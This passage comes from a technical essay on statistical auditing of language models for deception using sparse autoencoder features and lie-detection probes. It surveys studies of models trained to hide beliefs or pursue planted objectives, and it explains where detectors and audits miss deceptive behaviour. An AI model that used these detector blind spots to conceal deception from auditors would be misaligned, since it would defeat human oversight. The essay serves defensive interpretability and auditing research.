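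In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They fixed the feature directions at random values in some dictionaries, and the patterns that determine when features fire in others. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. When the researchers used features to edit specific facts, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73, against 0.72. A third, less strict version let the directions move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves room for a learned component up to three-quarters as large as the random one. Good scores from that version are therefore weaker evidence that random directions are enough.

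The same team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four dictionary types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A dictionary that scores well on standard measures may therefore lack a mechanism for rare deception, and searching that dictionary would miss the mechanism even if the search never raised false alarms.

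### An atlas of normal features

A better baseline for an audit would show what is normal in other trained models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to build one from five open models with 7–9 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They made two atlases, each a shared dictionary of 65,536 features trained on four of the models. They held out the fifth model to audit, which was Mistral for one atlas and Qwen for the other.

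To audit a new model, the researchers run the same text through it and the four reference models. They keep the atlas fixed and fit only a linear map from its features to the new model's activations. They then train a second, smaller dictionary on the residual, which is whatever the map cannot reconstruct. The reference models help define the atlas's features, while features in the residual dictionary reflect something the atlas did not capture.

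The atlas can show that a feature with an alarming label is common across models. One feature is described as "Phishing, tracking, rumor-spreading, and other deceptive or harmful requests", and the atlas records support for it in all five models, including the held-out Mistral. Finding this feature in a sixth model would give an auditor almost no evidence about whether that model is deceptive.

Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary by training each held-out model to pursue odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing for Ptolemaic astronomy. They ranked features by how much more strongly each fired in transcripts showing the objective than in matched controls. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On the Mistral models, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary dictionary and ninth in a dictionary trained jointly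 on the audited model and one reference model. When they suppressed the top six residual directions during generation, the share of answers promoting the objective fell from 100% to zero.

This is good evidence that removing shared structure makes a planted objective easier to find, but it does not give a false-alarm rate. Every model in the ranking test had a planted objective, the researchers already had transcripts that displayed it, and some feature always ranks first. A feature is also not suspicious just because it is in the residual, because even without a planted objective, Mistral's residual dictionary had 2,939 active features and Qwen's had 6,723.

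The Qwen result also shows how much "normal" depends on the choice of reference models. When Wu and Che replaced Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction, its predictions changed about seven times as much as when Qwen had been one of the models used to build the atlas. Qwen's residual included features for emergency powers and for law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced the share of social-issue answers with a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% and left 100 answers on unrelated topics essentially unchanged, so the features do seem to influence the answers. But Wu and Che note that the four reference models were all Western-trained. If the atlas had included a model with training closer to Qwen's, the same features might have counted as normal.

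### How little 20 harmless models can show

Suppose an auditor runs the full search on 20 comparable harmless models and gets no hits, then runs it on the model under investigation and gets a hit. Testing only 20 harmless models is not enough to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate.

Let r be the chance that the whole search flags a harmless model. If the models are independent, the chance of no false alarms in 20 is (1 − r)²⁰. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is

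r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 14%. Even if the search always flags a faulty model, the auditor can then claim a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.14, or about 7. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of harmless models, assuming no false alarms and perfect sensitivity.

| Harmless models tested | Upper bound on r | Likelihood ratio the auditor can claim | Probability of a fault, starting from 1% |
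|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 14% | 7.2 | 6.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 34 | 25% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 101 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,002 | 91% |

The true likelihood ratio may be much higher than the one in the table, but the tests don't show that it is. An auditor could average over the possible rates instead of using the upper bound. If every value of r from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, the chance of a false alarm on the next harmless model would be 1/22 after 20 clean results, giving a likelihood ratio of 22. A 1% prior would then rise to 18%. If the auditor had expected low rates from the start, the ratio would be higher, but more of it would come from that expectation than from the 20 tests.

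The same results look more impressive when reported as a p-value. If the real model scores higher than all 20 harmless ones, its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reading this as a 95% chance that the model is faulty would be the prosecutor's fallacy again.

Counting features instead of models does not tighten the bound. Twenty searches of a 32,768-feature dictionary make 655,360 checks. If none produces a hit and the checks are independent, α is below about 4.6 in a million with 95% confidence. But the next search also checks 32,768 features, which gives up to 0.15 expected false hits, so the chance of at least one is still up to 14%. The worked example for a whole dictionary assumed an α of one in a million. Supporting that figure in this way would take 92 harmless models with no false hits.

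The 20 models also have to be independent, and they rarely are. If they are variants of four base models, and variants of the same base behave alike, the auditor has only four independent observations and the upper bound rises from 14% to 53%. One false alarm among 20 independent models would raise the bound from 14% to about 22%.

### Using ordinary transcripts

Transcripts are much easier to collect than models. An auditor can run thousands of everyday conversations through the model under investigation, record how strongly a secrecy feature fires in each, and set a threshold that few of them pass. Anthropic used a threshold of this kind, the top 1%, for Claude Mythos Preview. If none of 3,000 independent, harmless transcripts passes the threshold, the false-alarm rate per transcript is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

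That rate applies only to transcripts like those in the calibration set. A feature for fraud may stay inactive in 3,000 conversations about recipes and homework, then fire when a user asks how to recognise a scam. The calibration set should therefore include many honest conversations about deception, as well as fiction, security advice and other material that might activate the feature. Passages from the same conversation should not count as independent transcripts.

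Searching many features still raises the chance of a false hit. If an auditor gives each of 200 features a threshold that 1% of ordinary transcripts pass, and the features fire independently, about 87% of ordinary transcripts will have at least one hit. The auditor should measure the rate for the whole search by counting how many calibration transcripts have any hit at all.

Even a precise rate per transcript shows only that a particular conversation is unusual for this model, not whether the model is faulty. If the model routinely misleads people, the "ordinary" conversations used to set the threshold contain the same behaviour, so the threshold rises and nothing looks unusual.

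### When the reference models share the fault

Comparable models can have the same weakness as ordinary transcripts. Developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so a fault in one may well exist in the others. All 38 models in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game lied at least once, so a reference set drawn from them would make lying look normal. Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all their reference models share counts as normal in the atlas and will not show up in the residual.

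The size of the error depends on the share of reference models that secretly have the fault. Call it f. If the search flags faulty models with probability s, then

measured rate = (1 − f) × true false-alarm rate + f × s

Suppose the true rate is 1% and s is 0.5, so the correct likelihood ratio is 50. If a fifth of the reference models have the fault, the measured rate is about 11% and the ratio appears to be only 4.6. The apparent ratio cannot exceed 1/f, which is 5 here, however good the search is. An auditor who responds by raising the threshold until every reference model passes may also make the search unable to detect the fault.

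This error makes a faulty model look better than it should. A reference set of models that are too simple has the opposite effect. Small models with narrow training may rarely activate any feature for deception, so a larger model that can discuss fraud, fiction and espionage will look suspicious by comparison.

Testing the reference models' behaviour beforehand only partly solves the problem, because one reason auditors search inside models is to find faults that behavioural tests miss. A stronger approach is to build the reference models from one base model, training some copies to have a particular fault and others, for the same length of time, on harmless data. Researchers then know which copies they gave the fault, and can measure false alarms on the harmless copies and sensitivity on the faulty ones. But every copy inherits whatever faults the base model had.

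## Choosing a correction for multiple comparisons

An auditor who can measure how often harmless features pass a threshold can also choose a threshold that accounts for the size of the search. Several statistical methods do this, and they are called corrections for multiple comparisons. They support different conclusions, so an auditor can apply one correctly and still misinterpret the result.

Without a proper correction, a field can publish thousands of findings that don't replicate, as genetics did. Bayes Forum's *Bayesian Multiplicity Control* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes studies that looked for links between about 20 diseases and 100,000 genes, or 2 million tests per study. About 50,000 such papers appeared between 1997 and 2007, and almost none of their findings replicated. Some estimates put the replication rate as low as 1%.

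The auditor in the earlier example has 100 transcripts that contain lies and 100 that do not. For each of 32,768 features, they compare its average strength in the two groups and calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature is unrelated to lying. At the conventional 5% threshold, about 1,600 unrelated features would pass.

### Limiting the chance of any false hit

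The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false hit in the whole search. To keep it at or below 5%, the auditor divides 0.05 by the number of tests:

0.05 / 32,768 ≈ 1.5 in a million

This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The limit therefore holds however strongly the features are correlated. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a feature's difference has to be about 4.67 standard errors above zero, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

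Correlation between features makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary. If the dictionary consisted of 4,096 groups of eight features that always fired together, the search would amount to 4,096 tests. The chance of a false hit at the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.6%, and the auditor could use a threshold eight times looser without raising that chance above 5%.

Permutation can find that looser threshold without estimating the correlations. The auditor shuffles the labels 999 times, as in the earlier test of the best feature, and records the best feature's score in each shuffle. The threshold is the score that only 5% of those best scores exceed. Shuffling the labels leaves each transcript's features intact, so features that fire together in the real data still do so in the shuffled data.

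This also takes less computation than testing each feature separately. With N shuffles, a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so a single feature would need about 655,000 shuffles to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Excerpts from one conversation are not independent, so each shuffle should move their labels together.

### Limiting the share of false hits

An auditor who wants a list of features to investigate may accept a few false hits if most of the list is sound. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all reported hits. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with

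k × q / m

where q is the target rate and m is the number of tests. They find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below this figure and report every feature up to that rank. The table shows ten features with a target of 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Rank × 0.10 / 10 | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | Yes |
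| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.068 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | No |

The highest rank that passes is the fifth, so the auditor reports five features, including the third, which missed its own threshold. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would report only the two features with p-values below 0.01. The procedure accepts all five because, if all ten features were harmless, an average of about 0.5 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Five did, so roughly a tenth of them could be false positives.

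If no feature is connected with lying, every hit is false, so the share of false hits is 100% in any search that produces a hit. Keeping the average share to 10% then means that at most 10% of such searches produce any hits, which is as strict as a 10% family-wise limit. The procedure becomes more lenient as more features show real differences. Lies and honest answers usually differ in topic and style, so hundreds of features may differ for reasons unrelated to deception, and each one allows more false hits elsewhere in the list.

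The limit also applies only to the average over many searches. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) explains that when tests are correlated, the share of false hits can vary widely. The procedure may report nothing in most searches, then far exceed the target share of false hits when it does report something.

### Adjusting the prior instead

Bayesian methods account for the size of a search in the prior rather than by changing p-values, just as the posterior formula for a flagged feature divides the prior probability of a fault among m candidates. *Bamboozled by Bonferroni* (2024), a paper in the philosophy of science, points out that strict Bayesians never adjust at all if "adjusting" means changing reported p-values. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (Scott and Berger, 2010) explains that the evidence for one fixed statistical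 model over another doesn't change when more candidate variables are added to the search.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Bonferroni Adjustment* (Westfall, Johnson and Utts, 1997) connects the Bonferroni correction with a prior that assigns a fixed probability, such as 50%, to every tested effect being absent, however many tests there are. With 32,768 independent features and a fixed probability of 50%, each feature has a prior probability of about 1 in 47,000 of having a real effect.

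A 50% chance that the model has a fault may be far too high for an audit that starts without any known misconduct. Suppose the dictionary certainly contains the mechanism of any fault and the search detects it half the time. A single hit at the Bonferroni threshold then raises a prior of 50% to 91%, but it raises a prior of 1% to only 9%, so in the second case the hit is probably false even though it survived a strict correction.

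Scott and Berger recommend learning from the data what share of the variables matter. If the analyst starts by treating every share as equally likely, the prior odds for a model with no variables over a model with one particular variable are 30 to 1 when there are 30 candidates, and 60 to 1 when there are 60. For the dictionary they would be 32,768 to 1. The penalty shrinks as more variables prove useful, and the prior odds against adding a tenth variable out of 30 are only about 2 to 1, so this approach suits a fault that involves many features.

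The same prior is a poor choice for deciding whether a model is clean. It assigns a probability of only 1 in 32,769 to no feature mattering, so the auditor has to set that probability separately. A common shortcut, which uses the single share of relevant features that best fits the data, can be worse. Scott and Berger prove that it assigns probability 1 to no variable mattering whenever the model with no variables fits best, even by a tiny margin.

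Prior information can also improve Bonferroni. *Multiplicity-calibrated Bayesian hypothesis tests* (2010) proposes looser thresholds for effects that seem most likely to be real, while keeping the total chance of a false hit fixed. An auditor could give half of the 5% to 20 features named in advance and half to the rest of the dictionary. Each named feature would then need a p-value below 0.00125, a threshold about 800 times looser than under an equal split. The other features would need 4.81 standard errors instead of 4.67, a small increase that is worthwhile if the list is good.

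### How knockoffs work

Testing features one at a time can flag irrelevant features under any of these thresholds. Suppose a secrecy feature helps to predict lies and a courtroom feature does not, but the two often fire together. Both will differ between lies and honest answers, and with enough transcripts both will pass any correction. One-at-a-time tests can also miss features that matter only in combination. In an example from Candès and colleagues, an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coins lands heads, so neither coin predicts it alone.

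Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced a method that asks whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. It compares each feature with an artificial copy, called a knockoff. Candès and colleagues later extended it to settings where nobody knows how the features relate to the outcome. In the audit example, it would work as follows:

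1. The auditor generates a knockoff of every feature without looking at which transcripts contain lies. The copies have to reproduce the relationships among the originals so well that swapping any features with their copies would leave the overall statistical pattern unchanged.
2. They train one classifier to predict lies from the originals and copies together, and measure how much it relies on each.
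3. For each feature, they subtract the importance of the copy from the importance of the original and call the result W.
4. They choose the lowest threshold t that keeps the estimated share of false hits at or below the target q, and report every feature with W of at least t.

The copies contain no information about lies that the originals lack. If a feature adds nothing, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore shows roughly how many useless features have large positive scores. The rule in the last step is

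(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With 40 features at or above t and 3 at or below −t, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.

When Candès and colleagues used knockoffs to reanalyse a genetic study of Crohn's disease, they made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. But the method suits some audits badly. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a search with a 10% target must report at least ten features or none, so it can never report just one mechanism. The method can also miss duplicated features. If a dictionary contains two identical secrecy features, neither adds information once the other is known, so the method treats both as useless.

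### A test on sparse autoencoder features

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to a dictionary of 32,768 features from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, through the model. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated knockoffs from a normal distribution, and set a target false discovery rate of 10%. The method selected 129 features, about a quarter of those tested.

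The method could select 129 features at this target only if at most 11 had scores as far below zero as the selected ones were above it. If the knockoffs were sound, that is good evidence that many of the 129 carry information about sentiment. Some of the other 383 may carry it too, because a feature can miss the threshold when the data are too weak to detect it. The result is therefore not good evidence for Enkhbayar's conclusion that they are noise. Useless features are expected to get some negative scores under this method, but he interprets features with strongly negative scores as misleading patterns.

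The main uncertainty is whether the knockoffs are sound. The guarantee requires the auditor to know how the features are distributed. Sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time and never negative, so their distribution is far from normal. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract using a normal distribution as a substitute, but later writes that the method makes no assumption of normality.

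Simulations show that this substitution can fail badly. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested 100 variables, of which only 30, chosen at random, were nonzero in each observation. Knockoffs that matched only the averages and correlations, as Enkhbayar's do, failed to keep false discoveries to the 10% target. Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, drew data from a mixture of three normal distributions and modelled it as a single normal distribution. The false discovery rate was about 56%, against a target of 20%. Modelling the data as a mixture lowered the rate to 18%.

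Other results are more reassuring. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) proved that the excess of false discoveries is proportional to the errors in modelling each feature given the others, so small errors cause only a small excess. In simulations, the approximate knockoffs in *ARK* (2023) mostly kept false discoveries within a 20% target. On real data about HIV mutations, which are either present or absent, *Deep Knockoffs* found that the simple method exceeded its target only slightly.

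An auditor can find out which case applies with a check described in *Deep Knockoffs*. The check keeps the real features but generates artificial labels from a few known features. The auditor runs the whole procedure on these labels many times and counts how many of the selected features are false. Enkhbayar doesn't report such a check. He also used a single random seed. *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that results can vary with the random draw of the copies, though repeating the draw and combining the results reduces this variation.

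Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee would not cover the other 32,256 features, or 98% of the dictionary. Selecting the most active features without looking at the labels doesn't bias the test, but it favours common features. The mechanism of an occasional deception could well be rare, and Enkhbayar accepts that his selection may miss rare but important features. He needed to limit the number of features because he had only 4,096 sentences from which to estimate the correlations among them.

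Sentiment is also a much easier target than deception. Labelled film reviews are plentiful, while few auditors have thousands of confirmed lies from one model. The labels also describe the model's input, not its behaviour, so the selected features show that its activations contain information about sentiment. The study reports the classifier's accuracy only on its training data (77%).

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

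Guo, Li and Chen measured how far predictive features differ from causal ones in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). They studied GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling facts and doing arithmetic. They selected features with a test of predictive importance and a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. For each feature, they compared two estimates of how much the model's answer would change if the feature were strengthened. One came from a linear probe fitted to ordinary prompts, and the other from the gradient, which gives the model's actual sensitivity to a small change in the feature.

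The effect calculated from the gradient was typically only 3–5% of what the probe implied. The results of small steering experiments closely matched the gradient. When the researchers removed single features entirely, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probes because they read only the last token of a prompt. In three of the four models, they predicted essentially no change for about a third of the selected features, mostly because those features fired only on earlier tokens. A prediction of zero counted as wrong.

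In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a feature's rank and its effect but doesn't measure how common that gap is.

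They also prove that more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily close the gap. Steering can push activations in directions that ordinary prompts never do, and data from ordinary prompts barely constrain how the model responds there. A correction for multiple comparisons makes it less likely that an association is a coincidence, but no threshold, however strict, can show that the association is causal. The gradient is a much better guide for small interventions and takes only one extra backward pass per prompt, so an auditor can easily add it to a search.

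### Picking one hit from a longer list

Barber and Candès explain that if a procedure with a 10% false discovery rate reports 100 discoveries, one can expect at most about ten to be false. For Enkhbayar's 129 features, that would be at most about 13. The 10% rate applies to the whole set, so the most alarming feature may have a higher chance of being false, because alarming features may be false much more often than the rest.

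Suppose a search covers 1,000 features and flags 4% of those that don't predict lies. Half of the 900 features with ordinary labels do predict lies, because they track topics on which the model often lies, and the search flags all of these. The other 100 features have labels such as "manipulation", and none of them predicts lies.

| | Features searched | True hits | False hits | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
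| Ordinary labels | 900 | 450 | 18 | 4% |
| Alarming labels | 100 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 22 | 5% |

The list as a whole easily meets a 10% target, but every alarming hit on it is false. An auditor who plans to report alarming features should define that group in advance and apply the correction within it. If they plan to report only the most striking hit, they need to limit the chance of any false hit.

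Selection also makes effects look larger than they are. The largest of 32,768 independent scores from a standard normal distribution is about 4.1 on average. With 100 lies and 100 honest transcripts, the top feature would therefore appear to differ between the groups by almost 0.6 standard deviations even if no feature were related to lying, and many researchers would call that a medium-sized effect.

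Real effects that pass the threshold also tend to look larger than they are. A feature whose true score is 4 passes the Bonferroni threshold of 4.67 only when chance raises its measured score enough, which happens about a quarter of the time. When it passes, its measured score averages about 5.3, a third too high. A stricter threshold makes this inflation worse because the feature needs more luck to pass.

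In Enkhbayar's study, the evidence that the selected features are real comes from the comparison with the knockoffs, not from the difference in scores between selected and rejected features. He reports that the selected features scored much higher, with a standardised difference of 1.79, which he calls large and meaningful. But he had used those same scores to divide the features. Splitting random numbers from a normal distribution into the top quarter and the rest gives a difference of about 2.7 by the same formula.

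### Whether one suspect needs a correction

Balding and Donnelly argue that corrections for multiple comparisons don't belong in a criminal trial. A correction divides a fixed chance of error among all the tests, but a court has to decide about one defendant. Whether someone else in the database might have matched by chance doesn't affect the case against him, so the court has no reason to demand stronger evidence just because the police tested other people and eliminated them.

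They add that the correction would make most DNA evidence worthless if courts applied it consistently. The police often keep testing suspects until one matches. With enough time and cooperation, such a search is certain to find a match, so by the logic of the correction the match would prove nothing.

The objection holds for a model when the auditor already knows that the model told a particular lie and wants to know whether the flagged feature produced it. Some mechanism must have produced the lie, so the auditor can use the posterior probability for that feature, which already accounts for the size of the dictionary. They don't need a separate penalty for the other features they tested.

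It fails when the auditor has no known lie and would call the model deceptive if any feature passed. Each feature then adds another way to reach that conclusion, so the auditor needs to know the chance that a clean model produces at least one hit. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001), a guide for medical researchers, similarly says that confirmatory studies must adjust when they combine several tests into one final conclusion.

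The objection is also weaker for anyone who sets a policy for many audits. A developer that tests 200 clean models a year with a 5% family-wise error rate should expect about ten false accusations. Without a correction, there could be nearly 200. The error rate matters to the developer even though it does not give the probability that any particular accusation is true.

### What a strict correction misses

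A strict threshold produces fewer false alarms on clean models but misses more faults. The feature with a true score of 4 would pass a single test at the 5% level about 99% of the time, but it fails the Bonferroni threshold for the full dictionary about 75% of the time. If the auditor had first named it in a list of 20 features and searched only those, it would pass the Bonferroni threshold for that list about 88% of the time.

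Scott and Berger's simulation shows the same trade-off for a Bayesian correction. They mixed ten variables that had real effects with 90 that had none. Without the correction, the analysis gave seven of the real variables and ten of the useless ones a probability above 50% of having an effect. With the correction, only four real variables and no useless ones were above 50%. One real variable's probability fell from 91% to 34% when the number of useless variables in the search rose from one to 90.

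More data reduces the loss. Four times as many transcripts would double the true score from 4 to 8, and the feature would almost always pass. The threshold also rises slowly with dictionary size. A dictionary about a thousand times larger, with 34 million features, raises the Bonferroni threshold from 4.67 to only about 5.9 standard errors. An auditor would need about 60% more transcripts to keep a 50% chance of detecting the same effect. A strict correction therefore makes an auditor miss many more real effects when there are only a handful of incidents to study, but few more when transcripts are plentiful.

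How strict the correction should be also depends on what follows a hit. If a hit leads to an afternoon of steering experiments, missing a real fault is usually worse than checking several false ones, so a false discovery rate of 20% or more may be sensible. If the auditor plans to announce that a model is deceptive, controlling the family-wise error rate is a better minimum, and the prior probability still matters.

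| Question | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Could the best hit in the search be chance? | Permutation of the largest score, or Bonferroni if only p-values are available | A hit can pass and still probably be false if faults are rare |
| Do any of a few features named in advance stand out? | Bonferroni within the list, or a larger share of the error rate for those features | The list may omit the mechanism |
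| Which features deserve further study? | Benjamini-Hochberg | The limit applies to the whole list, not to one feature picked from it |
| Which features add information beyond the others? | Knockoffs, after a check with artificial labels | Results depend on how well the copies imitate the features |
| How probable is it that this feature is the mechanism? | Posterior probability, with the prior spread over the search | The answer depends on the prior probability of a fault |
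| Does the feature change what the model does? | Gradients for small changes, then steering or removal | No correction for multiple comparisons can answer this |

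## Testing the hit on fresh evidence

A hit that survives a correction may still be a coincidence, and the most direct way to find out is to collect new data. The 1992 committee on DNA evidence proposed doing this by testing additional loci that had not been used to pick the suspect.

The same reasoning applies to a feature. Suppose a harmless feature passes a test on new transcripts 5% of the time. If the new transcripts are independent of the old ones, that rate is the same even for a feature that scored highest of 32,768 on the old transcripts. The auditor runs only one test on the new transcripts, so m is 1 and the 5% threshold needs no correction. If they test ten features instead, m is 10 and a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%.

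Unlike the 1992 committee, an auditor can also keep the evidence from the search. In the earlier example, a single hit in the full dictionary had a 13% chance of being the mechanism of a fault, or odds of 0.154. If the new test passes a real mechanism 80% of the time and a harmless feature 5% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the odds to about 2.5, a probability of 71%. The odds before the new test already account for the size of the search, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for it again.

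New data also remove the exaggeration that comes from selecting features for their high scores. In the earlier example, a feature with a true score of 4 averaged 5.3 when it passed the Bonferroni threshold. On an equally large new set of transcripts, it would average 4.

### Fixing the claim before the test

A full follow-up has five steps:

1. Freeze the hit. The auditor writes down the feature, its layer, its dictionary and its threshold, then predicts when it should fire and what should happen if they suppress it.
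2. Test those predictions on new prompts.
3. Try to break the label with text that should fool the feature if the label is wrong.
4. Intervene on the feature and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.
5. Consult a second method that could disagree.

If the auditor adjusts the threshold or switches to a neighbouring feature after seeing the results on the new transcripts, those transcripts become part of the search, and the auditor needs another set for the next test.

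Fresh data of the same kind can rule out chance but can't show that a feature's label is right, so the new prompts should differ from the old ones in more than their details. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about history and science, but every lie followed the same template, so the change of topic may have tested little. The paper leaves transfer to other formats for future work. Similarly, the financial-transactions feature that DeLeeuw and colleagues found would probably pass a test on new insider-trading prompts, because the deceptive responses would still contain trades.

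### Lying, or words about lying

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for trying to show that a feature's label is wrong, although it is about reasoning. Earlier researchers had identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. But worked solutions are full of phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", and a feature that only detects those phrases would also pass the comparison.

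The team repeated the comparison for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences in each. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They counted a statistically significant rise of at least 0.2 standard deviations as sensitivity to the words, and a rise of at least 0.8 as strong sensitivity. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features met the lower standard, and at least 23% met the higher one.

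For 248 of the remaining features, a language model then guessed what pattern each one detected and had up to ten rounds to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text with the pattern but no reasoning, which had to activate the feature at more than half its previous maximum. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning, which had to keep the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

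That zero is not decisive, because a feature that responds slightly to "wait" could respond much more to reasoning, and a language model with ten attempts may be able to fool even a useful feature. An auditor who copies the method should also run it on a feature whose meaning is well established, to check that such a feature can pass. The study is still strong evidence that a large difference in a feature's activation between two sets of texts doesn't justify a label, because the team chose these features for having the largest differences.

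Ma and colleagues also use a simplified model to explain why sparse autoencoders might favour stock phrases. Suppose reasoning text always produces a cue of strength 1 in one direction, along with varied content of the same total strength spread over 100 directions, typically about 0.1 in each. The training penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while only about 1% of the varied content's energy (its squared strength) remains. The autoencoder then has a clear feature for the phrase and almost nothing for the reasoning. Lies also vary in content, so a sparse autoencoder could easily favour words that often accompany them in the same way.

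For the chatbot that told a user whether a heater was safe to leave on overnight, the auditor could try these texts:

| Text | If the feature tracks lying | If it tracks words about lying |
|---|---|---|
| An honest summary of a fraud trial | Quiet | Fires |
| An honest answer about the heater, with "secret" and "lie" inserted | Quiet | Fires |
| "Yes, it's fine overnight", after the model has read a warning against it | Fires | Quiet |
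| The same false answer in different words | Fires | Quiet |

Another test is to give the model a manual that wrongly says the heater is safe. The model's answer would then be false but sincere, so if the feature still fires, it may track falsehood, or the topic of heaters, more than lying.

### Whether detectors carry over to other kinds of lie

A detector that responds to some kinds of real lies may miss others. Most of the evidence concerns probes, which researchers train on labelled lies and honest answers. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

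In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether detectors also catch lies that a model learned in training. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is female. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. Three detectors that did not read this reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81–0.85 on lies told under instruction, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning gave away.

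Balanced accuracy doesn't show how strongly a flag indicates a lie. A score of 0.52 could mean that a detector flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. It could also mean that it flags 52% and 48%, a ratio of about 1.1. The detector that fell to 0.52 in this study still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its problem was that its threshold had been set on ordinary chat.

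Spontaneous lies are probably closest to what auditors are looking for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. It separated instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous lies from honest answers. This weakness wasn't visible in the overall AUROC, which pooled both kinds of lie.

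Some detectors score lies as less deceptive than honest answers. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on direct lies and tested them on a model's false denials that it knew how to do something hazardous. In Mistral Small 3.1, a standard linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13–0.14 and caught at most 1% of the denials. A probe trained on examples of these denials, each followed by a question about deception, reached 0.94–0.95, so the activations did contain information that could identify the denials. In a comparison on another model, SAE features generally did no better than raw activations.

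von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suggest one reason for such failures. They tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a character's claim as a lie if the model's default persona would reject it. That definition is debatable, but the probes' errors are still informative. Most did well on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the default persona and the false ones from the character. In that test, however, the system prompt alone gave away which answers were false. When the same character prompt preceded both, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

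In another test, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. When the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the options were "[11]" and "(13)". All but one of the probes tended to rank the wrong answers as more truthful, which suggests that those probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the model was told to answer falsely, and it scored 0.98 even when both answers followed the character prompt.

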